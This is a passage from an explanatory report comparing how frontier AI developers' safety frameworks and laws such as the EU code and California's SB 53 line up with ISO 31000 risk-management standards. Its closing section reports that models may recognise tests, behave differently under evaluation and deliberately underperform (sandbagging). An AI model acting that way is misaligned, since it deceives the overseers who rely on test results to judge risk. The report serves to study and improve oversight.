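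| Evaluation | Risk assessment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Systemic risk acceptance determination |
| Treatment | Risk mitigation | Risk treatment | Safety and security mitigations |

The code leaves less to the company than ISO 31000, which lets an organisation decide for itself which risks to look for. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the code requires a developer to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company cannot drop any of these on the grounds that it has no bearing on the company's own objectives.

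The code uses ISO's steps, but that doesn't prove its drafters took them from ISO 31000. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts the code in the same group as the proposal by Campos and colleagues. According to the paper, both build indirectly on risk management standards and on company safety frameworks, and such proposals often leave the relation implicit.

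The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, addresses standards more directly. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer is "large" if it trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Developers of such models with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing a report on each new model and reporting critical safety incidents.

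The legislature named no standard for the disclosures, and an analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as light-touch. A developer could mention ISO 31000, a different standard, or very few standards.

The rest of the list in SB 53 overlaps with the ISO process but doesn't follow its order. Developers must describe their capability thresholds, their mitigations, how they review both before deployment, and when they update the framework. The legislature did part of the risk identification itself by defining catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The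 law lets each company decide what probability of such an incident is acceptable.

Much of this came from the companies' existing practice. The legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of laws up to June 2026, similarly concludes that in US states the modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the strictest failed.

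### The standards that companies name

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, the first such plan from a major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and uses tiers to rate a model's capabilities. Anthropic mentions no ISO standard in its announcement. Elsewhere it presents its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI management as independent validation of its risk frameworks, and lists ISO 27001, for information security, among its certifications.

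OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is meant to meet both California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). It does not mention ISO 31000. The company says that ISO 42001, NIST's framework and frontier safety laws inform its approach to risk management, and it credits METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. For security, it names ISO 27001 and three related standards on cloud services and privacy.

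Even so, anyone who knows ISO 31000 would recognize the structure of OpenAI's document. Its headings cover identification, analysis, "acceptance determination" and mitigations, in the same order as the EU code. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level unless further mitigations bring it down. It defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for instance, and the highest includes a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. These tiers work much like the risk indicators of Campos and colleagues. However, OpenAI does not publish a maximum acceptable probability of harm, and it uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

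Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index criticizes the companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

The preference for ISO/IEC 42001 probably arises because an auditor can certify a company against it, whereas ISO 31000 offers no certification. This matters under SB 53, which forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework and lets the state's Attorney General seek penalties. Legal advice in the National Law Review also suggests that companies align their frameworks with ISO/IEC 42001 or a NIST document on generative AI. But the certificate covers how a company manages its work on AI, and a company can hold one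 without stating how likely a catastrophe would have to be before it kept a model off the market.

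## Comparisons with company practice and the dispute over fit, from 2025

By 2025, enough AI companies had published safety frameworks for researchers to check them against the standards step by step. In October that year, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a study led by Marta Ziosi that compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC Guide 51 and ISO 14971, a standard for medical devices.

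### Gaps on both sides

Under ISO 31000, an organisation defines its risk criteria by consequences and likelihood. The five companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, and they rarely explain why they set a threshold at a particular level. Anthropic came closest to giving a reason, since it modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Ziosi's team also couldn't tell whether a company's fourth level for weapons and its fourth level for automated AI research represent comparable risks.

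The companies start from a fixed list of dangers when they identify risks, and most never define "risk". OpenAI, however, refers explicitly to marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. OpenAI lists a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, which excludes any harm that nobody can yet measure, however large.

The most serious gap is in risk analysis. The companies rely heavily on model evaluations but don't make clear how they turn test scores into estimates of likelihood and severity. If the coding agent from the earlier sections deletes the wrong file in 3 of 100 dummy folders, the company still has to find out how often customers give it folders like these, how many keep backups, and how much harm a lost file does them. A developer that reports a model's score on a virology test also has to work out what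 the score implies about the likelihood and severity of harm.

At the evaluation step, Meta ties its thresholds to three decisions: release, do not release, or stop development. Microsoft compares the risk before and after safeguards, as Guide 51 recommends, but few other companies separate the two. Companies list safeguards they may apply but seldom say how they will implement them.

The standards also have gaps. Anthropic and Microsoft run a preliminary test on each model and a fuller one only if the first shows warning signs. Ziosi's team found no such trigger even in Guide 51, which covers risk analysis in detail. The standards rarely mention testing by outsiders. Some companies have set up channels for reporting serious incidents, but none of ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 explicitly covers such reporting. This comparison relies on published texts, so a company may have better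 reasons for its thresholds in unpublished documents.

### Scores for written commitments

In December 2025, SaferAI, the non-profit behind the Campos framework, scored 12 company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

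| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Judging by the last column, there seem to be two different problems. Most AI companies haven't adopted good governance practices, such as risk committees and internal audit, that already exist in banking and aviation. In risk analysis, even the combined best score is poor, perhaps because nobody has yet developed the methods. Companies scored lowest on the search for unfamiliar dangers, with nine at zero and the other three at 10% or less.

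These figures measure companies against the design by Campos and colleagues, not against ISO 31000. The design's risk tolerance is stricter than anything ISO 31000 requires, so a company could follow ISO 31000 and still score badly. SaferAI was also grading companies against its own design, and it had helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations behind every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

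The scores also reflect what companies wrote, regardless of what they did afterwards. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A threshold set far too high to be reached would still earn credit. Rankings that count wider conduct give different results. Meta scored 21% here, slightly above Google DeepMind, but the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

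Companies have since revised their frameworks. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted documents. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in the third version of its framework, which was published in February 2026, too late to be scored. It publicly explained the change at length. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed in May.

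Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They wrote that company frameworks "do not fully align with international risk management standards", but they cite one source for this and do not list the mismatches, so the statement adds little new evidence. The people involved also overlap, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI worked on the Campos design and the scoring, and led a chapter of the international report, while Siméon Campos worked on both SaferAI papers and the Oxford comparison.

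### Whether ordinary risk management is enough

A company might answer that it has good reason to depart from the standards. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that conventional risk management may not be adequate for some extreme risks, so companies need safety frameworks as an additional layer. Developers have to prepare for abilities that no model has yet. The knowledge that helps a model find new drugs can also help somebody make a biological weapon. Developers also worry more about deliberate misuse than aviation engineers, who mostly try to prevent accidents.

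In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make the opposite complaint, that the companies fall short of ordinary risk management. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay in April 2025, but the three speak only for themselves. They reviewed five frameworks and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities. NASA frequently publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. In the petroleum industry, investigators use accidents and near misses to find risks that nobody had formally recorded, and managers must either sign off on each risk or plan a response.

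Collman and colleagues want AI companies to publish an estimate of the total risk they create, including an allowance for dangers they have missed. They think an extinction-level disaster is very likely, but readers who think it improbable can still ask for the estimate. The five documents include one from OpenAI, dated December 2023, which the company replaced later in 2025.

The two positions are compatible, because a method can be necessary without being sufficient. The Forum gives good reasons to do more than a conventional risk manager would, but a company should still state what residual risk it accepts.

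In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) keep the ISO structure but prefer Guide 51 for the content because it concerns harm to people. They list the unsolved problems at each step of the process but don't propose solutions. They also separate problems that challenge traditional risk management itself from those that arise because companies don't apply it properly, which helps in judging objections that it doesn't fit AI.

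### Models with no single intended use

Product safety engineers begin with what a product is for. A pacemaker has one purpose and a known kind of patient. But the same frontier model may write software and answer medical questions, and other companies may adapt it for uses its developer doesn't know about.

This is a bigger problem for Guide 51 than for ISO 31000. Under ISO 31000, a developer can set the scope as "our operation of this model over the next year" without listing uses. It can then work backwards from a harm, such as a failed power grid, as companies already do in threat modelling. For models used only inside the company, the developer can describe the setting fairly precisely.

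But working backwards only covers harms that somebody has thought of. The usual remedy is to monitor how people use the product after release, but Ziosi and colleagues found that data on the use of frontier models are limited and often provided voluntarily. The objection doesn't rule out using the ISO process, but risk identification is therefore much less complete than it would be for a pacemaker.

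### Limits on harm and limits on capability

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours applies to the harm itself. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the usual principle is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. It might require stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, without an estimate of how likely an attack is. Two models with the same ability can pose very different risks if one is available only through a monitored service and anyone can download the other. The threshold is practical because a developer can test an ability before release but cannot observe future attacks. Ziosi and colleagues accept it as a proxy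 for risk, but warn that safeguards become hard to justify when companies do not connect them to particular harms.

Developers say they lack the data for anything better. Engineers in established industries often build such estimates from the failure rates of components, since testing the aviation limit directly would take one aircraft 114,000 years of flying. AI has no comparable record for catastrophes. Three years without a catastrophe would hardly help a developer distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 10%, because the probability of three such years is about 97% in the first case and still about 73% in the second.

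ISO 31000 allows qualitative methods for such cases. Researchers can also divide a path to harm into steps and estimate each one, using test results where they exist. A group including Murray has done this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The results still depend on expert judgement, and attackers, unlike mechanical faults, adapt when defences improve, so a precise figure can mislead. But a company that releases a model has already judged the risk acceptable, and giving a wide range with reasons would at least let others examine that judgement.

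### Who accepts the remaining risk

When an organisation retains a risk under ISO 31000, outsiders may bear the harm. Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer and acceptance from their mitigation step because neither reduces harm. They instead follow the order of preference in Guide 51, which starts with safe design, as does the order in the AI Act.

This removes an easy option, but somebody still has to accept whatever risk remains. Guide 51 also ends with a decision that the risk is acceptable. Aviation differs mainly in who makes that decision, since the US regulator sets the limit and a manufacturer can't raise it to suit a new aircraft. For frontier AI, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision before release. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that decisions on acceptable risk need public discussion and appropriate governance. Until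 these exist, the companies decide what risk is acceptable, whichever of the two standards they follow.

### Marginal risk and the rising total

Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk. They reason that it adds little risk if people can already get the same dangerous help from a search engine or a rival's model. But each release can become part of the baseline for the next.

Suppose the models now available create a 1% yearly chance of some disaster, and each developer allows itself to add 0.1 percentage points per release. After 20 releases by various companies, the chance is 3%, though every developer has kept to its limit. A fixed ceiling of 1.5% would have allowed only the first five releases. The Forum calls this "risk creep", and Ziosi and colleagues refer to a "boiling frog" dynamic.

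European transport regulators also compare new systems with old ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art, which rules out small increases in risk that could add up. AI companies choose different baselines, such as human performance, their own last model or a competitor's.

The companies argue that a fixed limit would hold back a careful developer while careless ones went ahead, and the public might be no safer. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival released a similar model without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, but it too could reconsider its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without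 equivalent ones.

Such conditions slow the creep but don't cap the total, and ISO 31000 doesn't cap it either. Under the standard, an organisation should consider how its own risks combine, but no single organisation is responsible for the total across all developers, so only a regulator or an agreement among the companies could limit it.

### Slow standards and fast revisions

ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the third edition of ISO 31000 is still a draft. AI developers release models several times a year, so a standard that named particular tests or safeguards could be out of date before it was published.

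ISO 31000 leaves out details that change quickly, so it goes out of date slowly. Its advice to set criteria before looking at results applies as well to this year's models as to last year's. Companies and technical bodies can put the fast-changing details in shorter documents that they update often. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It sorts emerging practices for managing AI agents into life-cycle stages adapted partly from ISO standards. The report acknowledges that the risks do not stay within one stage, but keeps the stages so that its advice fits existing standards and rules.

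Fast revision also makes it easier for a company to weaken its commitments. xAI changed one of its commitments to a "may" in only six months. A company cannot rewrite an international standard in the week before a launch, so slow revision may be an advantage for the provisions that limit a company's discretion.

### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two. An aircraft wing, by contrast, behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Even without sandbagging, testers may miss an ability because they gave the model too little computing time or poor tools. Collman and colleagues conclude that a test result shows the minimum a model can do, while companies often treat it as the maximum.

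The error can be larger than it seems. If a coding agent deletes a wrong file in 2% of real sessions, but recognises three quarters of the tests as tests and makes no mistakes in those, the company will measure a rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the true one. The company could correct the figure if it knew how often the agent recognised a test, but it usually would not know this.

Under ISO 31000, analysts should consider how much confidence an estimate deserves. The EU code goes further and requires a safety margin for abilities that tests failed to reveal. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave out such margins. A margin would help with ordinary errors, but nobody can choose the right one for a model that may be hiding an unknown share of its abilities.

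Some risk treatments depend less on the test. Removing the agent's permission to delete files protects customers whether the true rate is 0.5% or 2%, provided the agent cannot get around the restriction, but it also means the agent can no longer tidy a folder for them. For a frontier model, the equivalent might be to withhold access to certain tools or not to release the model at all. A company under commercial pressure will find either hard to justify when its own tests show nothing wrong.
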